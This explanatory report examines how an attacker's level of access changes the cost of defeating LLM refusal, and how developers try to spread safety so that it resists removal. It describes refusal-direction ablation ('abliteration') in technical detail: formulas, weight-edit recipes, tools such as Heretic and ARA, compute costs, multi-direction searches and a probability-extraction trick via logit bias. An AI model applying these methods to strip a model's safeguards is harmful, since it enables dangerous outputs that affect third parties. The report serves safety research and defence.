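# How an attacker's access to a language model changes the cost of relying on one safety mechanism

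## One safety mechanism, three levels of access, and two meanings of cost

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make it a chat assistant, developers train it to follow instructions but decline some, such as requests for help with a weapon. This behavior is called refusal, and a trick that gets around it is called a jailbreak. Here, a safety mechanism is anything inside or around a model that causes it to decline a harmful request. It may be a pattern in the network's own computation or a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model or probe that checks inputs, outputs or activations and can block an exchange.

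How hard it is to jailbreak a model depends partly on the mechanism behind its refusals and partly on what the attacker can access. Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights (the numbers set during training), run the model and alter it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send prompts through an application programming interface (API). Researchers have found that refusal in many open-weight chat models depends largely on one direction, or a small group of directions, in the model's internal activations. An attacker who has the weights can remove that direction, but one who can only send prompts can't see or change it.

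### Activations, the residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, first turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then passes that vector through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one token's vector alone. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a contribution and adds it:

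after attention: x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

after the MLP: next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities.

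A vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow. A common hypothesis in the study of language models holds that they represent many concepts as such arrows: the further the activations extend along the arrow, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the arrow that goes with refusal. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, where the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun its answer. Then they took the difference in means:

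r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging removes much of the variation between prompts, such as topic and wording, and leaves what separates the two groups. The formula yields one candidate for each combination of layer and recorded token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more prompts of each kind and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with the least change to the model's other behavior.

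That selection step matters, because a difference between two averages shows only that the two kinds of prompt look different inside the model. To earn the name refusal direction, the vector has to cause refusal. The test by addition puts r into the residual stream while the model processes a harmless request. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, then declined on the ground that the information could be dangerous. The test by removal, known as directional ablation, uses a projection. With r scaled to length one, and h for the activation at some layer and token,

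h′ = h − (r · h) r

The dot product r · h measures how far h extends along r. Subtracting that multiple of r from h removes the part of h along r and leaves the part at right angles to r unchanged. For example, if h = (5, 0) and r is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), then r · h = 3. Subtracting 3r = (1.8, 2.4) from h gives h′ = (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with r is zero. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, divide by the squared length of r so that the same operation works when r can have any length.

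Arditi and colleagues added r at a single layer but ablated it at every layer and every token, since any layer might otherwise write the component back. Someone who holds the weights can get a mathematically equivalent result permanently by editing the matrices that write into the residual stream so that they never produce that component. On 13 open chat models, removing r sharply reduced refusal, and adding it induced refusal. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what r does, and note that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. They also warn that the finding may not carry over to models they did not test, including proprietary ones.

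Researchers disagree about whether there is only one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging and found several, including cones of them. Each cone is built from a few perpendicular vectors, and every sum of those vectors with non-negative coefficients also controls refusal. They also showed that perpendicular directions can still depend on one another, because removing one at an early layer alters what the later, non-linear layers compute, which may change the other. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the other unaffected.

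A model can have several refusal directions, even independent ones, without having a backup. Coalson and Hong ablated a single difference-in-means direction in each of four models, and the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose sharply. Any other directions in those models did not preserve refusal, so Coalson and Hong conclude that the redundancy was not functional. If a model refuses only when several internal features are all active, those features are like lamps wired in series, which all go out when one fails, and each extra feature is another place where refusal can be disabled. Functional redundancy is like wiring the lamps in parallel, because each mechanism can cause refusal when the others are disabled. Without it, a component whose loss disables the whole safety behavior is a single point of failure, no matter how many other components researchers find near it.

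### What an attacker can see, change and repeat

Security researchers classify attackers by access, from white-box to black-box. When considering redundancy, it helps to divide access into what the attacker can observe, what they can change, and how often they can try again.

| Access | See | Change | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, token probabilities, text | Weights, activations, prompt, and everything that runs around the model | Without limit, on the attacker's own hardware |
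| Gray-box | Text, and sometimes more, such as token probabilities | The prompt, and sometimes more, such as the opening words of the answer or, through a fine-tuning service, the model's behavior | As often as the provider allows |
| Black-box | Text | The prompt | As often as the provider allows |

The gradient of an output measures how that output would shift under a tiny change to each number in the input or the weights, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to make. Without gradients, an attacker has to find useful changes by trial and error. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples one chooses. Several providers have sold it as a service, which lets customers modify a model without access to its weights.

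An attacker who has the weights also controls the prompts and filters used with the model. Arditi and colleagues point out that a white-box attacker can leave out the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Similarly, a safeguard classifier protects a downloaded model only while the person running the model keeps the classifier on.

The freedom to repeat matters as much as the other two. GCG, a well-known attack, uses gradients to search for a string of odd-looking text to append to a request. Optimizing one short string takes about 256,000 queries to the target model, by the figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who runs the model on a private machine pays for the computing time, but if the queries go to a hosted service, the provider can count them, slow them down or cut them off. Rate limits may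 also keep evaluators who can test only the commercially available version of a model from getting statistically significant results, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Published definitions of the levels differ, so a reader who compares attack results across papers has to check which one applies. Token probabilities, for example, have been classed as black-box, gray-box and white-box information. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defenses, used three settings. In their white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture and parameters, observes internal states and can compute any gradient. In "black-box with logits", the attacker sends inputs and receives the model's scores or probabilities for all possible tokens. In "black-box, generation only", the attacker receives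 only the finished text. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class sampling probabilities as gray-box, as do Charnock and colleagues. Coalson and Hong list attacks that exploit logits as white-box.

Commercial interfaces have blurred the line between black-box access and greater access. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that returned the log-probability of the likeliest token and let the customer bias the model toward a chosen token. According to the paper, a customer can use these two features to recover the log-probability of any token by searching for the smallest bias that makes that token the likeliest. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision. An ordinary customer of such a service therefore sees more than text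 without being granted special access. One reason to keep probabilities out of the black-box class is that they can reveal details of the architecture, such as the width of the model's internal vectors, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Researchers disagree just as much about how to classify fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access and for a level just below, which they call de facto white-box, where the user can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as gray-box and fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) as white-box. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses white, gray and black for the attacker's knowledge and lists capabilities separately. One of these capabilities, "model control", covers both public fine-tuning interfaces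 and downloadable weights. Taken literally, NIST's general definitions would make someone who downloads an open-weight model a gray-box attacker, because they count an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data as gray-box.

In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues recognize only white-box and black-box attackers. Their black-box attacker can revise prompts repeatedly and practice on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker holds. Their threat model excludes fine-tuning and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" in a different sense. Its typical grey-box party is a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals.

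Some of this disagreement arises because the papers have different purposes. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues ask what access a trusted evaluator should receive, while Nasr and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ask what an attacker can do. In this report, white-box access means that the attacker holds the weights, because the provider cannot monitor, repair or withdraw the attacker's copy. Gray-box access means that the attacker lacks the weights but can fine-tune the model through a service, see token probabilities, or write the beginning of the model's answer. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as many times as the service permits.

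### Two meanings of cost

The seven cases below test the claim that a single low-dimensional refusal mechanism is a decisive liability in an open-weight model, because an attacker can locate it with a few hundred prompts and delete it. According to this claim, the same weakness matters less behind an API, because the provider hides the gradients and activations an attacker would need to find it.

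Experiments directly support the claim about open weights, but the claim about APIs is inferred from what the attacker lacks. One reason to accept the inference is that, as Casper and colleagues observe, black-box access conceals which components a system has, so an outsider cannot study an input or output filter separately from the model. An attacker who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a classifier, and so which to work on next. However, the direction is still in the model even when the attacker can't see it, and a prompt that happens to suppress it works just as well if the attacker doesn't know it exists. Coalson and Hong report that successful jailbreak prompts do tend to suppress it. An attacker may also develop a prompt on a surrogate model, and weights that are closed now may later become available.

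"Liability" in this claim can mean two things. One is total exposure, or how easily an attacker with a given kind of access gets harmful answers from the current model. The other is the part of that exposure that redundancy would remove, or how much more the same attacker, with the same access, would have to spend if the model had several mechanisms instead of one. Let C₁ be the attacker's expected expense against a model with one mechanism, and C₃ against a model with three. A low C₁ means high exposure, and the ratio C₃/C₁ is the factor by which redundancy multiplies the attacker's expected expense.

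A more exposed model does not necessarily gain more from additional safety mechanisms. A model whose weights anyone can edit may be badly exposed but gain little if the attacker's tools work on all the mechanisms at once, while a hosted service may be less exposed and gain a lot. Someone who takes "decisive liability" to mean that redundancy would fix the problem risks adding mechanisms where they help least.

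Both quantities are harder to measure than to define. Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under an attack, as scored by a stated judge. The choice of judge affects the rate. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases of apology. That method would count gibberish as compliance, so they added a second model to rate whether each answer was unsafe. Nasr and colleagues caution that such rating models can also be manipulated.

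A success rate also leaves out how much work the attack took. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how much work that takes. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense. That is a sound standard for claims of robustness, but it is little help in estimating C₃/C₁, because a defense that multiplies the attacker's work by ten before failing gets the same result as one that adds no work.

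### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how access changes the value of redundancy. Suppose a model has one refusal mechanism, and an attacker draws each prompt independently at random from those they might try. If each draw has a 0.3 probability of suppressing the mechanism, the attacker needs 1/0.3 attempts on average, or about 3.3. Now suppose the model has three mechanisms, each with the same probability of being suppressed.

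| Arrangement | Chance that one prompt succeeds | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Three, each sufficient for refusal, failing independently | 0.027 | 37 |
| Three, each sufficient, but one prompt in ten suppresses all of them | 0.11 | 9 |
| Three, each sufficient, always failing together | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Three, all of them necessary for refusal, failing independently | 0.66 | 1.5 |

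Nearly all the benefit of using three mechanisms comes from their failing independently. When they do, the chance of suppressing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, and the attacker's expected number of attempts rises about elevenfold, to 37. When they always fail together, three mechanisms protect the model no better than one. A shared weakness that only a tenth of prompts exploit reduces the expected number of attempts from 37 to 9. The last row shows the series arrangement, in which three features make the attacker's task easier than one would.

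Feedback to the attacker also reduces the gain from adding mechanisms. If the attacker could tell when one of three independent mechanisms had failed, and could keep that success while working on the next, they would need about 3.3 attempts for each mechanism, or 10 in all. A bare refusal doesn't reveal whether one of the mechanisms has failed. Token probabilities might, since they can show a refusal becoming less likely before the text of the answer changes. This is one reason to treat them as a separate form of access.

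An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't depend on luck, so there are no probabilities to multiply. The attacker finds a direction, deletes it, checks whether the model still refuses and, if it does, looks for the next. Three mechanisms take about three edits instead of one, so the work roughly triples. Nearly all of that work is finding the directions, since one projection can remove any number of known directions at once. Coalson and Hong use such a projection when they train models to refuse without the directions already found. An edit also works for every later request, whereas an attacker who optimizes a prompt for one request may have to start again for the next.

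A single fine-tuning run may remove all three mechanisms, which could bring the ratio C₃/C₁ down to about one. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the desired answers more likely, and the attacker does not need to know how many mechanisms there are or where they are. An attacker who trains directly for harmful behavior does need examples of harmful answers, which, as Arditi and colleagues point out, directional ablation does not require.

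The seven cases test the assumptions behind this arithmetic. Real mechanisms may not fail independently in response to a prompt, an editor may not have to find them one at a time, and a fine-tuning run may or may not remove them all.

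## Removing refusal by editing an open model's weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it to stop refusing, then use the edited copy for any request. The simplest known method, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the refusal direction from the weights. Researchers have since tried it on larger and newer models. Removing one direction leaves many refusals in place on some of these models, though other edits often remove most of them.

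### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, or weights. Some developers had taught their models to refuse by fine-tuning, and others by preference optimization, which trains a model toward the answers that raters prefer. A single direction controlled refusal in both groups, so the finding doesn't depend on one training method.

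Arditi and colleagues conclude from the removal and addition tests that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The removal test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the original models refused nearly all of them. The addition test used 100 harmless instructions. The removal test shows that refusal fails without this direction, but other features may also be necessary.

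These tests changed the activations while the model ran. The permanent version changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here r again has length one, and rᵀ is the same vector written as a row. For any input v, the original matrix adds Wv to the stream, and the edited matrix adds Wv − r(r · Wv), which is Wv with its component along r removed. The edit applies to the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and those that produce the output of each attention part and each MLP. If none of them adds anything along r, the stream never has a component along r.

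The formula doesn't depend on the prompt, so a single edit covers every later request. The attacker replaces the old matrices with the new ones and then runs the model as usual, with no extra code or special wording in the prompt. Finding r takes no gradients, because the difference in means needs only the activations from a few hundred prompts. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5.

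They also compared the edit with other attacks using 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge model. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. GCG uses gradients to search for a string to append to each request.

| Model | No attack | Weight edit, default system prompt | Weight edit, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
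| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 | not reported |

The edit worked about as well as GCG on Qwen, although GCG has to search again for each request. On Llama 2, most of the edit's success depended on leaving out the system prompt. Llama 2's default prompt includes explicit safety guidelines, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that its wording alone doesn't explain the difference. The system prompt acted somewhat like a second safety mechanism in the Llama 2 models, because it blocked most harmful answers after the edit had disabled refusal. It doesn't protect against a white-box attacker, who can simply delete it.

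The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues give results for the largest model in each family on tests of general knowledge, science questions and grade-school mathematics, and no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. That may be because the test asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

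### The same edit on a 320-billion-parameter model

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) applied the edit to GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model has about 320 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the largest model in the original study. It also has a different architecture, a mixture of experts, in which most layers have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one MLP. For each token, a router selects 8 of the 288 experts in a layer, and one shared expert always runs.

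The model also has four parallel residual streams instead of one, which might seem to give the refusal direction somewhere to hide. However, the layers combine the streams only by multiplying each whole vector by a number and adding the results. If none of the four vectors h₁ to h₄ has a component along r, no such combination does either:

r · (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + a₃h₃ + a₄h₄) = a₁(r · h₁) + a₂(r · h₂) + a₃(r · h₃) + a₄(r · h₄) = 0

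To find which weights the edit has to change, Shi and colleagues divided the matrices that write to the residual stream into three groups: attention, the feed-forward weights that run for every token (the "dense" group), and the routed experts. They removed r from the output of each group, and of each combination of groups, while the model answered 256 harmful prompts. A judge model from another developer labeled the answers.

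| Groups edited | Share of prompts refused | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | |
| Attention | 0.910 | 0.039 |
| Dense | 0.934 | 0.016 |
| Experts | 0.801 | 0.148 |
| Attention and dense | 0.883 | 0.066 |
| Dense and experts | 0.654 | 0.295 |
| Attention and experts | 0.408 | 0.541 |
| All three | 0.173 | 0.776 |

If the effects simply added up, editing all three groups would remove as much refusal as the three separate edits combined. It removed almost four times as much:

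0.039 + 0.016 + 0.148 = 0.203

0.776 − 0.203 = 0.573

0.573 / 0.776 ≈ 0.74

About 74% of the effect therefore appears only when the edit covers several groups at once. Shi and colleagues warn that this figure describes how the edit behaves and doesn't show where in the model refusal is located.

A threshold could produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't test for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attention writes 3 units along r, the dense group 1 and the experts 4, and that the model refuses whenever the total is above 2. Removing any one group leaves at least 4 units, so the model still refuses. Removing both attention and the experts leaves 1, so it complies. If the threshold varies from prompt to prompt, the refusal rate falls a little with each single edit and sharply with the joint one.

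On this explanation, refusal in GLM-5.3-Flash has a kind of redundancy, because it largely survives the loss of any one group of weights. But all three groups write along the same direction, r, so an attacker who has found r can remove it from every group with the same formula. The redundancy therefore adds almost no work for the attacker.

An attacker who misses one of the groups may remove little of the refusal. Software for the conventional recipe looks for matrices by name. In GLM-5.3-Flash it finds attention and the dense group but misses the routed experts, because the model's code stores them in a different format. The program finishes without an error, but the edit reduces refusal by only 0.066 out of a possible 0.776. A developer who tested a model this way might conclude that it resists the attack, even though the edit skipped most of the relevant weights.

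Shi and colleagues then saved the full edit into the weights and tested the model on seven sets of harmful prompts. Refusal fell by 41 to 89 percentage points. The largest drop was on MaliciousInstruct, from 97% to 8%. The smallest was on ForbiddenQuestions, from 51% to 10%, because the original model already answered about half of those questions. After the edit, refusal was highest on SimpleSafetyTests (48%) and StrongREJECT (38%). Four tests of general ability showed no detectable change, although one used too small a sample to rule out a drop of up to 3.7 points.

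To test whether the drop in refusal came from removing r or just from editing so many matrices at once, Shi and colleagues removed a random direction at right angles to r instead. The model then refused 98.7% of the StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 99.3% with no edit and 32% with r removed. This is good evidence that r matters, but they tried only one random direction, and testing several would make a stronger control.

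### The refusals that survived

After the edit, GLM-5.3-Flash refused least often in some of the areas where a capable model could do the most damage. On HarmBench, it refused none of the 31 prompts about cybercrime and about 16% of the 19 on chemical and biological topics. On StrongREJECT, it still refused 62% of the prompts about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services.

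One possible explanation is that refusals in the resistant categories depend on a different direction, or a small group of them. Shi and colleagues looked for such a group using 81 prompts about violence, sexual content and hate. They built 12 edits, which removed between one and twelve directions (the edit's rank), and tested each on 73 other prompts from the same categories. The original model refused 98.6% of these prompts, and the edited versions refused between 20% and 47%.

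All 12 edits removed most of this refusal, but none removed all of it, and higher ranks didn't consistently remove more. Refusal was 38% at rank 1, 23% at rank 3, 47% at rank 5 and 20% at rank 8. The rank 8 figure is uncertain because about 16% of the answers reached the length limit before the judge could classify them as refusals or compliance. The remaining refusals persisted when Shi and colleagues removed r from every relevant matrix while the model ran, so overlooked weights and rounding errors in the saved file can't explain them.

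If a separate mechanism causes these refusals, it would be a candidate for functional redundancy, at least on those topics. The evidence doesn't yet establish that one does. Eighty-one prompts are few for finding up to twelve directions, and a different kind of edit might remove the remaining refusals.

The work is a company preprint from Continuum AI and covers a single model. The edited weights are public, so other researchers can check the refusal rates, but Shi and colleagues withheld the code and the direction. Anyone repeating the experiment on groups of weights has to rebuild the method from its description. A replication would be most useful for the 74% figure, which may be specific to GLM-5.3-Flash. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), an independent study, can't settle whether it is, because its main comparison uses only dense models, which have no routed experts.

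### Whether newer models are harder to edit

Practitioners call removing refusal by editing weights "abliteration." Heretic is an open-source tool that automates it. Heretic's developer claims that removing refusal directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on new ones, while a newer method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), still works. Young set out to test this claim. ARA adjusts each targeted matrix, without looking for a refusal direction, so that the outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless prompts and the outputs for harmless prompts stay about the same.

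Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, using ARA and three direction-based methods (four on the smallest pair). For every model and method, Heretic tried 100 versions of the edit. Among the versions that changed the model's first word on harmless prompts very little, Young kept the one with the fewest refusals. A judge model, WildGuard, then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

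Changes in the table below are in percentage points, and a positive change means the newer model refused more often than the older one. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any method achieved on each model.

| Pair | Change before any edit | Change after direction-based edits, on average | Change after ARA | Lowest refusal left, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% → 14.0% |
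| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% → 18.0% |

Removal did not become harder in every case. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best, since direction-based edits left far more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, while ARA worked on both. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA's effectiveness seemed to drop more than that of the direction-based edits. The newer Qwen and Mistral models also refused more before any edit, so a higher refusal rate after editing doesn't by itself mean that the edit worked less well.

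Many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair with a different random seed, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The +14.2 for ARA in that pair fell to zero. Young estimated in two ways how much such variation would affect the larger models, and only the OLMo increase for direction-based edits exceeded both estimates. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. In the Gemma pair, the increase came entirely from 200 malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled, and the change reversed on the public test sets.

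Architecture can also make a model look more resistant than it is. The Gemma and OLMo models in the study rescale each attention and MLP output before it enters the residual stream, multiplying each number in the vector by a different amount. This can restore part of the direction that an edit removed. For example, the vector (3.2, −2.4) has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8), but doubling its second number gives (3.2, −4.8), whose dot product with r is −1.92. GLM-5.3-Flash avoids this problem when it mixes its four streams, because it multiplies every number in a stream by the same amount.

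Young corrected for the rescaling in one of the direction-based methods. Refusal then fell further on all four models, by 3.1 to 19.9 points, but in the newer Gemma model the correction also lowered average performance on tests of ability by 21.4 points. The correction didn't eliminate the difference between the two OLMo models, so the rescaling doesn't fully explain that difference.

For an attacker, the best available method matters more than the average. On Gemma-4-31B, the simplest edit left refusal at about 90% of the prompts, but ARA reduced it to 0.6%. Other people had also published edited versions of some of these models. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version, and one version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both kept their average performance within one point of the original. For each of the four larger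 new models, at least one known edit reduced refusal to 4% or less.

An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. A second judge classified as harmful about three quarters of the answers that edited models in the larger pairs gave and WildGuard did not count as refusals. Young did not have people check either judge's classifications, and each result for the larger models comes from a single search. These problems mostly affect comparisons between generations, and give less reason to doubt that people can remove most refusals from current open models.

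### One direction, several directions or a cone

If refusal involves more than one direction, removing only one may leave the rest working. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) argue in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that refusal in many models involves several closely related directions. The original method averages all the harmful prompts, which hides differences between them. Piras and colleagues instead use a self-organizing map, a grid of points that an algorithm spreads through the data so that neighboring points represent similar prompts. They subtract the average for harmless prompts from each of 16 points to get 16 candidate directions, and an automated search then picks two to seven of them to remove together. With only one point on the map, the method gives approximately the original direction.

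They tested it on the same 159 HarmBench requests that Arditi and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage that got a harmful answer.

| Model | One direction, from averages | One direction, from optimization | Two to seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1 | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8 | 45.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.7 |
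| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0 | 76.1 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B with an added defense | 5.0 | 1.3 | 25.8 |

Removing several directions worked best on every model, but the gain varied widely. In the Qwen 7B and Qwen2.5 3B models, removing one direction produced most of the effect. In Gemma 2, removing one well-chosen direction worked almost as well as removing several, so the weak result from averages was due more to the choice of direction than to the number removed.

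The Llama 2 result is also hard to interpret. Piras and colleagues got no harmful answers after removing one direction, and say they could not reproduce the 22.6% rate that Arditi and colleagues had reported for the same model and benchmark. Both results come from tests with the default system prompt. When Arditi and colleagues left out the prompt, removing one direction gave 79.9%, more than the 59.1% from removing seven directions with the prompt in place. The two setups differ in other ways, but some of the extra directions may have served to overcome a system prompt that a white-box attacker can leave out.

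In Young's study, by contrast, removing a single direction left less refusal in seven of the ten models than removing four directions from a self-organizing map. The single-direction method first takes out the part of the direction shared with the average harmless prompt, and it preserves the size of each row of the weight matrices. This isn't a direct test of what Piras and colleagues did, because Young changed several details of the map method and searched a narrower range. On GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues found that adding a second direction to r changed refusal on StrongREJECT from 32% to 31% or 25%, depending on the direction. The larger drop came from adding a random direction, and they did not test whether either change was more than chance.

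Researchers also disagree about how the directions relate to each other. Wollschläger and colleagues describe cones built from perpendicular vectors. Piras and colleagues object that requiring perpendicular directions could exclude useful ones, because their own directions often point in similar ways. Their table doesn't show which view is correct, because they removed only the best direction that the cone method found, not the whole cone. Other studies that Young reviews also disagree. Joad and colleagues found several distinct refusal directions, but steering with any of them had nearly the same effect. Pan and colleagues found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller perpendicular ones that modified its effect.

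The dispute over geometry matters less to someone who can remove several directions at once. Suppose an attacker has found k directions that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Standard algebra turns them into k perpendicular directions that cover the same space. If Q is the matrix with those perpendicular directions as its columns, each of length one, then

h′ = h − Q Qᵀ h

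removes all of them together. It makes no difference whether the original directions were nearly parallel or already perpendicular. A cone contains infinitely many directions, but each is a sum of the same few vectors, so removing those vectors removes the whole cone.

Removing several directions instead of one makes the search larger. There are 120 ways to choose two directions out of 16, and 11,440 ways to choose seven. Piras and colleagues got the results in the table with a guided search of at most 512 trials, although on some models the results stopped improving after five or six directions. Each trial involves running the edited model on a set of prompts and judging the answers, which an attacker can automate on private hardware. Removing more directions may also damage abilities that rely on the same part of the activations.

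An attacker can also use ARA, which doesn't require knowing how many directions there are. On the larger models, Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based method and 81 minutes for ARA, both on one Nvidia H200, a data center processor. If redundancy forced an attacker to switch from the first method to ARA, the median search time would rise by a factor of 4.5 but would still be under an hour and a half on one processor. Larger models require more hardware. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues list eight H100s, an earlier Nvidia processor, along with a few hundred harmful prompts and about five minutes of writing to disk.

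The attacker has to do this work only once per model, and other people may not have to do it at all. Young found that versions with refusal removed were already public for nine of the ten original models in the study. Anyone can download such a version without finding a direction or running a search. Redundancy could make the first edit take several times more work without hindering anyone who uses the result.

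This estimate assumes that some edit will eventually work well. None did on one model that Piras and colleagues tested, a version of Mistral 7B with an added defense that redirects the activations associated with harmful answers. The best combination of directions got harmful answers to only 26% of the requests.

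## Spreading safety across an open model

Refusal is easiest to remove by editing a model when it depends on a small part of that model. A developer can therefore try to spread refusal so widely that no small edit removes it. In several studies from 2026, models retrained this way resisted some edits far better than the originals. However, an attacker who holds the weights can also retrain the model, which doesn't require finding the parts that cause refusal.

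### Teaching a model to refuse without its main refusal neurons

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, propose distributed safety alignment (DSA), a method that works on the neurons in a model's MLPs. An MLP computes a long list of numbers from a token's vector, then multiplies that list by a matrix to produce its contribution to the residual stream. Each number in the list is the activation of one neuron.

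DSA starts by estimating how much refusal depends on each neuron. Xie and colleagues pair harmful prompts with refusals and compute a loss L, which is high when the model gives those refusals a low probability. If a neuron has activation a, setting it to zero would change the loss by about

ΔL ≈ −a × ∂L/∂a

For example, if a is 2 and the gradient ∂L/∂a is −0.3, switching the neuron off raises the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. If the gradient is +0.3, switching it off lowers the loss, and DSA gives the neuron a score of zero. DSA averages these scores over many tokens and prompts, then ranks all the neurons.

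Xie and colleagues then hold the 8,000 highest-ranked neurons at zero while they retrain the model to refuse 2,000 harmful prompts and answer ordinary ones. The model has to learn to refuse using other neurons. To keep refusal from depending on another small group, they also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons at every training step, a technique called dropout. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

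A simplified calculation shows why dropout favors spreading. Suppose that refusal depends on a sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, one from each neuron. If dropout switches off each neuron with probability p, and scales up the others to keep the average the same, the variance of the sum is

p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

One neuron that contributes 10 units gives a sum of squares of 100. Splitting the same total equally among ten neurons reduces the sum of squares to 10, which makes the variance ten times smaller. High variance means refusal often fails during training, which raises the loss, so training favors spreading the contribution across neurons. Xie and colleagues present this as a local approximation and say it doesn't guarantee that the model ends up with fully independent mechanisms.

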